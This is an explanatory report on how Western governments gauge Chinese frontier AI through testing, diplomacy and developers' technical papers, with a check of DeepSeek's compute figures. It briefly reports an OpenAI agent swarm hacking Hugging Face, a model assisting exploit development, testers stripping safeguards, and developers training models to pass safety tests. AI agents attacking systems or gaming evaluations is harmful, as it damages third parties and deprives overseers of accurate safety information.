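# How Western and allied governments learn about Chinese frontier AI progress

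## What is there to learn about Chinese AI progress, and where could it come from?

Several Chinese companies build general-purpose AI models that are months behind the best American ones. Western governments and their allies want to know how capable those models are, how the companies made them and what the next ones will do. Because they have almost no direct access to the people who know, they read the companies' papers, download and test the models, gather intelligence, and listen to American companies and the American government.

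A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model that counted as frontier at the start of 2025 is ordinary now.

### The developers and their models

Four Chinese developers come up most often. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is an offshoot of a hedge fund, and its releases in early 2025 surprised many governments. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models; it grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Other developers include MiniMax and StepFun.

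A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use such a model however they like, including for cyber attacks. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed-weight, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's app or programming interface.

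Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that many Chinese firms publish their models' weights along with a detailed technical report. The report is the developer's own paper on a model's design, training and test scores. Most of the top American models stay closed. A foreign government can run an open-weight model on its own machines, as often as it likes and without the developer knowing, and its testers can remove the model's safeguards to see how it behaves without them. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can read the testers' questions, change the model or shut the account halfway through a test. Even developers that publish weights usually don't publish the training data, the failed experiments or the costs.

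### The government testers

Two government bodies have tested Chinese models and published results. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It published its assessments of Chinese models up to summer 2026 under that name, but by November it had taken the name in the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to that page, its job is to make voluntary testing agreements with private developers and to assess the systems of "adversary" countries, how widely people abroad adopt foreign systems, and the state of international competition. The assessments include a search for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone could deliberately set off.

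ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reports that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told ABC that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The halt in publishing also matters to allies, since those without a private channel to Washington see only what it publishes.

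Britain set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) after the first AI safety summit in 2023. The institute tests what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It has more than 100 technical staff, and its tasks include sharing its findings with allies. It has compared the hacking abilities of Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models.

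### Why governments want to know

One reason to follow Chinese progress is to judge whether export controls work. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. According to Chan, the controls have slowed Chinese developers in the near term by keeping large-scale computing out of reach, but the developers still trail closely, and the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry faster. If a government cannot tell whether a strong Chinese model came from clever engineering, smuggled chips or computers in a third country, it cannot tell which part of the policy failed, if any.

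Cyber defence is more urgent. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model's cyber capabilities resembled those of Opus 4.6, which the American developer Anthropic had released only four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Stricter safeguards would have provided limited protection, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around them. Defenders therefore want to know what models attackers will be able to download, preferably before those models are released.

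The same fact complicates safety policy. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. If a model with dangerous knowledge is free to download from China, a rule that binds only American or European developers improves safety less than it appears to. The difference depends on how far the downloadable model trails the models under the rule.

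Talk of an AI race is another reason for governments to track Chinese progress. NIST (2026), in slides from March, lists tracking the strategic competition between the United States and China among CAISI's focus areas. Politicians and companies cite China's position to argue for lighter regulation, tighter chip controls or more public money, and a government needs its own assessment of that position to judge their arguments. Chan doubts that there is a single race. On Chan's account, Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about making models cheap to run, getting people to use them and putting them into factories, cars and robots than about having the most capable model. If so, a government that tracks only the top test scores is tracking the wrong thing, or at least only part of what matters.

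### Five things to know

"Progress" covers at least five separate things that a government may want to find out:

1. What released models can do.
2. What unreleased models can do.
3. How the developers made them.
4. What chips, money and people stand behind them.
5. What the developers and Beijing intend.

Released models are the easiest to assess, at least when their weights are public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment about three weeks later, on July 8. Even so, the estimated lag depended on the skill tested. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put GLM-5.2 six months behind on general ability. On hacking, it was four months behind. Estimates from different testers vary by more than this two-month difference.

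A released model provides only limited evidence about a developer's unreleased ones. The developer presumably has something at least as good in-house, but the release doesn't show how much better its unreleased models might be. This is the main obstacle to strategic warning, which is notice to decision-makers, before an event, that it is likely and why it matters. Even a very good test of last month's release doesn't provide such warning, which requires some knowledge of models that are still in training or finished but not yet announced.

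An account of how a model was made covers its design, its training data and methods, and the computing power used. Chan says Chinese developers rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which save computing power by using only part of the model for each piece of text. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns against their models, and Anthropic attributed some of them to Chinese companies including DeepSeek. Chan takes the campaigns seriously but does not think they fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese papers. The role of distillation matters to governments because better account security at American companies would slow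 a developer that depends on copying but have little effect on one with better methods of its own.

Many national and company totals are available for chips and spending. Chan cites figures that Chinese-made chips took 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia, the leading American designer, had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. It is much harder to establish what chips and money a particular developer has. Chan lists chip smuggling and the use of computers overseas among the likely ways Chinese developers keep up, and companies are unlikely to disclose either. Z.ai has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026 and has to publish accounts, but DeepSeek is private. Press reports gathered in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M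 After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) put the size of DeepSeek's latest fundraising at anywhere from $12 billion to $15 billion.

Intentions are the hardest of the five to establish, partly because different actors have different ones. By Chan's account, Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool for the whole economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can), while DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching it. The intention that matters most to foreign observers may be whether the developers plan to keep publishing. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) argue in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support played a substantial role in the rise of Chinese open-weight models but was not guaranteed to last. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may govern such models in tiers to balance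 their benefits against the security risks. Webster points out that observers have expected since January 2025 that developers would be forced to stop releasing open models, but the releases have continued. Still, a policy can change in a week, so even accurate knowledge of Beijing's intentions may be of little use a few months later.

### Six sources

Direct contact means meetings, visits or testing agreements with developers, or with go-betweens such as CnAISDA, the association China launched in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Published papers give the developer's account of a model. Downloaded models let a government run whatever tests it likes on the published weights. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit people and search Chinese-language records. American companies notice when someone tries to copy their models, and some of them sell the chips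 and computing power that Chinese developers want. American government tests are CAISI's assessments, which allies can use when Washington publishes or shares them.

The table sets out what each source could show in principle, when it works as well as it can.

| Source | Released models | Unreleased models | How they were made | Chips, money, people | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Yes | Yes, if the developer gives access | Yes, if the developer explains | In part | Stated plans |
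| Published papers | The developer's own scores | Hints | Much of the design, less on data | Some: chips, author names | Hints |
| Downloaded models | Yes, by independent test | A floor only | The design, not the data | Very little | No |
| Intelligence | Yes, but seldom needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American companies | Yes, by their own tests | Little | Signs of distillation | Chip sales, cloud use | Little |
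| American government tests | Yes | A floor only | A little | Very little | No |

The column for released models has many entries, but they overlap. If CAISI and a British tester both examine GLM-5.2, they start from the same file, so matching results can rule out an error by one tester but can't reveal anything Z.ai left out of the release. For unreleased models, only direct contact and intelligence offer more than a floor or a hint. The "yes" marks for intelligence are the most theoretical in the table, because they describe what an agency could learn with a source in the right place, and outsiders rarely find out whether it has one. Two of the six rows are American, and other governments get that information second-hand.

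### Access before release

Governments can examine some American developers' models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar partnerships since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson describing them as ongoing. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits.

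No government has announced a comparable arrangement with a Chinese developer. Private ones may exist, but none is publicly known. Without one, a British tester can't examine a Chinese open-weight model before its release. Once the weights are published, the tester can examine it more freely than a closed American model on public sale.

Early access to American models is less secure than the list of agreements suggests. In September 2026 the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI could test them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried in October. This dispute was between close allies, over companies that already worked with the testers.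 A Chinese developer that wanted to give foreign officials early access would presumably have to consider Beijing's view.

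## Do governments have any direct contact with Chinese developers?

Governments have some direct contact with Chinese developers, but very little that would tell them how good the next Chinese model is. Foreign officials have met Chinese developers at AI summits, and one developer signed an international safety pledge in 2024. China has a body that talks to foreign AI safety institutes, and China and the United States have had a formal AI dialogue since September 2026.

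### Companies and foreign institutes

Two Chinese model developers, Alibaba and Tencent (the company behind WeChat), attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. China's vice minister of science and technology also attended, and China signed the summit's declaration on AI risks alongside the United States. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined it, but China and its companies did not. UK AISI's early access to American models goes back to that plan, which has never included Chinese developers.

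Zhipu, now Z.ai, went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, as the only Chinese developer among the sixteen companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a framework stating at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't do so. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu and several other signatories missed the deadline.

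Even if Zhipu had fully complied, foreign governments would have learned little. Under the commitments, companies should share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", which in Zhipu's case means the Chinese government. Zhipu could also share them with the British or Japanese government, but the commitments don't require it to.

In January 2025, eight months after Seoul, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a listed firm without a licence. The department said Zhipu's research was helping to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. The pledge did not protect Zhipu from being listed, as other Chinese developers have presumably noticed.

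Most Chinese developers have made their safety promises within China. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments that a Chinese industry alliance had drawn up. The text partly overlaps with the Seoul commitments, including on tests for dangerous behaviour, but gives foreign institutes no role.

A testing or information agreement with a developer would be far more useful to a foreign government than any of these pledges. No such agreement with a Chinese developer is public, whether at UK AISI or its equivalents in Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the EU. An institute that had one might have good reason to keep it private, given how Washington would probably react. The EU also has legal powers over Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, but no Chinese developer was among the first signatories of its voluntary code of practice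 for general-purpose models in August 2025.

### CnAISDA and the other institutes

Governments' AI safety institutes also talk to one another. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was absent. It had no institute to send, and the members probably would not have invited one even if it had.

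Membership helps testers compare their methods. For the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see how far their methods agreed. Exercises like this help testers find out why two competent teams get different scores from one model, which they need to know before they can compare results on a Chinese model. Chinese testers did not take part, so their scores are harder for outsiders to interpret.

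China's counterpart, CnAISDA, launched three months later on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its English name describes it as an association, but the term "research network" in its Chinese name is more accurate. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to explain what CnAISDA is and does.

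According to their account, a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Invitations to foreign meetings, including Bletchley, gave the subject more standing in China. When Britain and America founded their institutes, well-connected Chinese experts set up a body that could deal with them and was acceptable to Beijing. The leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

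CnAISDA's members are existing institutions:

- Universities, above all Tsinghua, which also supplies CnAISDA's address and telephone number.
- Government-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.
- Research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, including one, CCID, that mostly works on industrial development and had little previous connection with AI.

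Singer and colleagues suggest that setting up CnAISDA as a network spared the government from having to "pick winners" among these institutions. It also let China join international discussions without imposing binding safety rules on its own developers. CnAISDA's leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear, so a foreign official who hears from CnAISDA can't easily tell whether the view is the government's or Tsinghua's.

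As of mid-2025, CnAISDA didn't test frontier models itself, but several of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Some of their tests, like British and American ones, checked for dangerous knowledge, for instance whether a model would advise a user on making hazardous chemicals. Others checked for answers that China considers harmful to its national image. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work was sometimes hard to judge.

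So CnAISDA had few results of its own to share and could not give foreign governments access to a developer. It may still be useful for introductions, because China's AI world is fairly small and Zhipu itself came out of Tsinghua. It may also help foreign governments understand Chinese intentions, because its experts advise people who make Chinese policy. Singer and colleagues saw signs of their influence in a speech by Xi Jinping. But someone who advises the State Council on AI risk won't necessarily know how DeepSeek's current training run is going.

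### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations came from foreign ministries and security agencies. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round under President Biden, although Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

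In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi returned to the idea of a dialogue but didn't formally set one up, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The dialogue began on September 20, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how it would work.

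The New York meeting was part of a round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report from the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. A treasury secretary and an economic policymaker can commit their governments but probably can't discuss training methods in any depth, which would limit what either side can learn. Having them lead the AI talks may also tie those talks to the state of trade relations, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

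The leaders endorsed the dialogue days later at their summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The next exchange is due "by" November 2026 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text.

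The two governments had agreed to have a channel but had not yet agreed what to send through it. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, published a commentary titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. In it, a person close to the Chinese negotiating team said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

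Bessent described a slightly wider agenda in a speech on November 10. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week was supposed to advance the dialogue.

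Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the clearest result on AI. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

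It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. On November 24, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What the official channels would carry

An incident channel covers only things that have already gone wrong, so a model that worked as intended would never trigger an alert, however capable it was. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models. If agents from a Chinese company did something similar, Washington would hear about it through the channel only if the company told Beijing and Beijing decided to pass it on. Washington would then learn that the agents existed and roughly what they could do, perhaps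 even if they ran on an unreleased model.

An exchange of testing practice would cover how each side examines models. American officials might learn which dangers Chinese testers look for and how thoroughly, and could use that to guess what Chinese developers expect their models to do soon. They would not learn how a particular model scored unless the Chinese side chose to share results. The published statements do not commit either government to sharing them.

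Gilad Abiri argues in the Caixin article that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Those duties could include testing and reporting, which would bring the talks closer to the information foreign governments lack. The proposal would also run into Trump's dislike of new rules. When the leaders agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said that new guardrails might make the United States lose its lead.

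American allies are not party to the dialogue or the channel. If a Chinese model caused a serious incident, Britain or Japan would hear about it through this route only if Washington told them, and they would have no independent way to check the account. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary calls for more countries to have a voice in AI discussions, but neither Washington nor Beijing has announced that any other country will join. Allies can hold their own talks with China. France and China issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024, and Singapore has a regular dialogue with China on digital policy. These talks also concern governance, and neither France nor Singapore has said that they include access to Chinese models.

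### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists, former officials and sometimes company staff meet in track 2 dialogues, where people speak for themselves and not for their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security since 2019, with Fu Ying prominent on the Chinese side. In 2023 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which also began in 2023, bring together senior scientists including Yao and the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. At their Beijing meeting in 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that AI development shouldn't cross, such as systems copying themselves without human approval.

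These meetings have continued through periods when the governments weren't talking, and some participants later helped to build CnAISDA. They are probably the best place for a foreigner to find out what senior Chinese researchers worry about. Their value for learning about capabilities is more doubtful. The Chinese participants have mostly been academics and policy experts, and an engineer who knew about an unreleased model would have strong commercial and political reasons not to discuss it. Governments also hear about the conversations second-hand, from participants who may have promised not to say who said what.

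### Why both sides keep their distance

The American government regards Chinese developers as rivals and, increasingly, as thieves. On September 8, twelve days before Bessent met with He, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Lim and Kok report that some analysts hope later rounds of the dialogue can deal with distillation. For now, a testing agreement would require American officials to work confidentially with companies that their government has publicly accused.

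Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen, Bessent said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models and that America's best defence was for its own companies to stay ahead. Bessent therefore has reason to want information about Chinese models but little reason to offer much in return.

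Suspicion of spying will probably make people in the American industry more wary of informal friendships with their Chinese counterparts, which are one of the ways news about models used to travel.

Beijing sees American policy as an attempt to hold China back. It says it takes AI safety seriously, but it objects to measures that would make it harder for China to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China considers America's "zero sum" attitude the main problem. When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that nobody should divide AI along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Beijing could easily see the International Network as one of those groups.

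Chinese developers have their own reasons to avoid contact with foreign governments. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A company that showed an unreleased model to foreign testers would also be showing it to governments that decide on chip controls, and an impressive model might give them an argument for tighter controls. The company would gain little from giving testers early access, since the weights will often be public within weeks.

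### Would closer contact help?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua security centre, told Lim and Kok that an incident channel can work without trust, as long as both countries accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Named contacts and agreed procedures would help each side find out early in a crisis what had happened and what the other intended. This seems right, though incomplete. If a Chinese model attacked a US network, American officials would want to know within hours whether anyone had ordered it.

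Some former American officials argue that talks also yield insight into Chinese progress. This is plausible, because Chinese officials who kept returning to the danger of models escaping human control would reveal something about what their developers had told them, and American experts might learn more from the details of a question than from any prepared statement. The benefit depends heavily on who attends. Talks between technical staff, for example from CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, would offer more chances to learn than talks between trade negotiators.

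Such insight would still be hard to check. A developer looking for investors may exaggerate its next model, and one worried about chip controls may play it down. Officials who repeat a developer's claims may not know whether they are exaggerated or understated. A British or American tester can run a downloaded model to check its published scores, but has no comparable way to check what a developer says in conversation.

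Sceptics can also point to 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts through the existing direct lines after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an alert system was easily achievable but might not be used effectively. It would also do little to reduce competition, since companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage. The lack of a role for private companies is also a serious gap because they would usually be the first to know of an incident, and only they know their unreleased models in detail.

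Sharing test methods also carries a risk. If American officials explained in detail how they look for dangerous abilities, a developer could train its models to do well on those tests without making them any safer. The officials could reduce this risk by discussing methods in general terms and keeping the questions secret, but that would make the exchange less useful. The same trade-off would apply to whatever Chinese testers shared.

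The case for more contact is strong for preventing accidents and misunderstandings, but weaker for learning about Chinese progress. Talks require few resources, and even a modest channel could prevent a bad mistake. But a foreign government could learn about an unreleased model with any confidence only if the developer gave the government's testers access, or if both governments accepted some form of mutual verification. Neither government has publicly offered either arrangement.

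## What do Chinese companies' own papers reveal?

Chinese developers have little to do with foreign governments, but many of them publish long papers about their models. Anyone can read these papers, so officials in Canberra or Ottawa have the same access to them as those in Washington. The papers often describe in great detail how a model works, but they contain much less about what the developer spent or what it tried and abandoned.

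### What a technical report contains

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is one of the more detailed company papers. DeepSeek published it in December 2024 along with V3, the model on which it built R1. The report describes V3 as a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). It also gives the number of layers and experts, the settings for each stage of training, and the number format DeepSeek used to speed up the arithmetic. A skilled team could rebuild a good part of the system from this description.

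DeepSeek describes its training data in less detail. It says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with more mathematics, programming and languages and less repetition than its predecessor's data, but it doesn't name the sources. It also doesn't describe failed runs or disclose its total number of chips or total spending.

Companies seldom write about unreleased models, but the "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" does. It says DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distilling it from a model in the R1 series. DeepSeek had let the public try a preview in November 2024, but did not release R1 until January 20, 2025. A careful reader of the report in December could therefore tell that DeepSeek had a reasoning model good enough to teach V3, but not how good the finished R1 would be.

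Technical reports also contain many test scores, but the developer chooses the tests and usually runs them. DeepSeek compared V3's base version with rivals using its internal software. For R1, it copied the scores of OpenAI's o1 from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. The research group Epoch AI counted 11 tests with scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, since developers tend to publish scores that make their own models look good.

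A model's training data may also have included the test questions. DeepSeek says it removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics. It admits that the filter could miss reworded questions, so tests from before 2024 may be unreliable. Government testers can avoid some of these problems by using questions that no developer has seen.

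### Do DeepSeek's numbers add up?

An outsider can check whether the main figures in the V3 report fit together. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the model takes about two for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count, so V3 needed roughly:

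6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage, known as pre-training. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and the chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. The total comes to about 9.59 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip must have averaged:

3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

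In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the H800's top speed at 989 trillion operations per second with ordinary 16-bit numbers. V3's chips would have averaged about 35 percent of that. No large training run gets close to the top speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. To estimate the cost of other Chinese training runs, Denain and Wu mostly assume 15 to 35 percent of the top speed.

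So 35 percent is plausible, if a little high. But DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chips' top speed, and they ran at only about 17 percent of that higher speed. Epoch AI made the same check soon after R1's release and got 23 percent, because it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek later described. It found no sign that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs, and thought it was harder to explain why the run had been so expensive.

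DeepSeek published more measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* in May 2025. It put the speed of each chip at 385 or 432 trillion operations per second, depending on how one counts attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text. The rule of thumb gave a lower figure, 343 trillion, probably in large part because it leaves attention out. The cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, it would need a little over 54 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours, to process 14.8 trillion tokens. That is within about 0.1 percent of the figure from December.

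This is a good match, but DeepSeek supplied nearly all the numbers. If it had actually used twice as many tokens and GPU-hours as it reported, all of these checks would give the same result.

The parameter count is easier to verify, because the weights are public. Epoch AI multiplied out the dimensions in V3's configuration file and got 653 billion parameters for the specialised experts alone, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. The weights contain no comparable record of how many tokens V3 was trained on or how many chips DeepSeek used.

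### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek adds 119,000 GPU-hours for training V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the last stage, which makes the model useful as an assistant. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

This figure became famous in January 2025, often as the price of developing V3, but DeepSeek had claimed something narrower. According to the report, the figure covers only the official training run and excludes:

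- earlier research;
- trial experiments on the model's design;
- trial experiments on algorithms and data.

The figure is a notional rent for chips, so it also excludes salaries. The cost table does not list the cost of making the R1 model that helped train V3.

Company filings suggest how large these omissions might be. When Z.ai and its rival MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, they had to disclose their spending on computing for research and development, which was $216 million and $141 million respectively over a year. Denain and Wu compared those sums with the estimated cost of the final training runs for each company's released models, which came to about 12 percent of the spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. An earlier estimate for OpenAI was about 10 percent. The rest of the spending went on experiments, generating training data and models that were never released.

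If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, a $5.6 million run would imply roughly $25 million to $58 million of computing for research and development. This is a loose guess, because the percentages have wide margins of error and cover a year of releases rather than one model. No DeepSeek filing exists to check the estimate against.

DeepSeek's total number of chips is just as uncertain. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, which it shared with its parent hedge fund. If so, the V3 report covers about 4 percent of them. Both numbers could easily be right, because a report on one training run need not mention chips used for other work.

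The papers show how export controls affected DeepSeek's engineering. To comply with the controls, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between H800 chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek therefore designed V3 so that each token would travel to at most four machines, and it set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units solely to move data. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* adds that the company's network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

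This is useful to an official who wants to know whether the controls had any effect, but it comes from a company with an interest in appearing to follow the rules. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek also had "large volumes" of the banned H100, according to CTV News. Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

### What peer review added to the R1 paper

DeepSeek's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first came out in January 2025 and was strongest on method. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each question, an early version called R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them against the known solution. Training then scored each answer against the others in its group:

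advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training, which used no human examples of how to reason.

Other researchers can test a claim like this by trying the method themselves, and many did. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for the journal *Nature*, judged from those attempts that the method works, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Claims about method are much easier to verify than DeepSeek's claims about cost, which outsiders can't test this way.

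The January version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper had no cost figures. They appeared in September, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with its supplement. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. Creating training data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This total excludes the cost of training V3, the base model.

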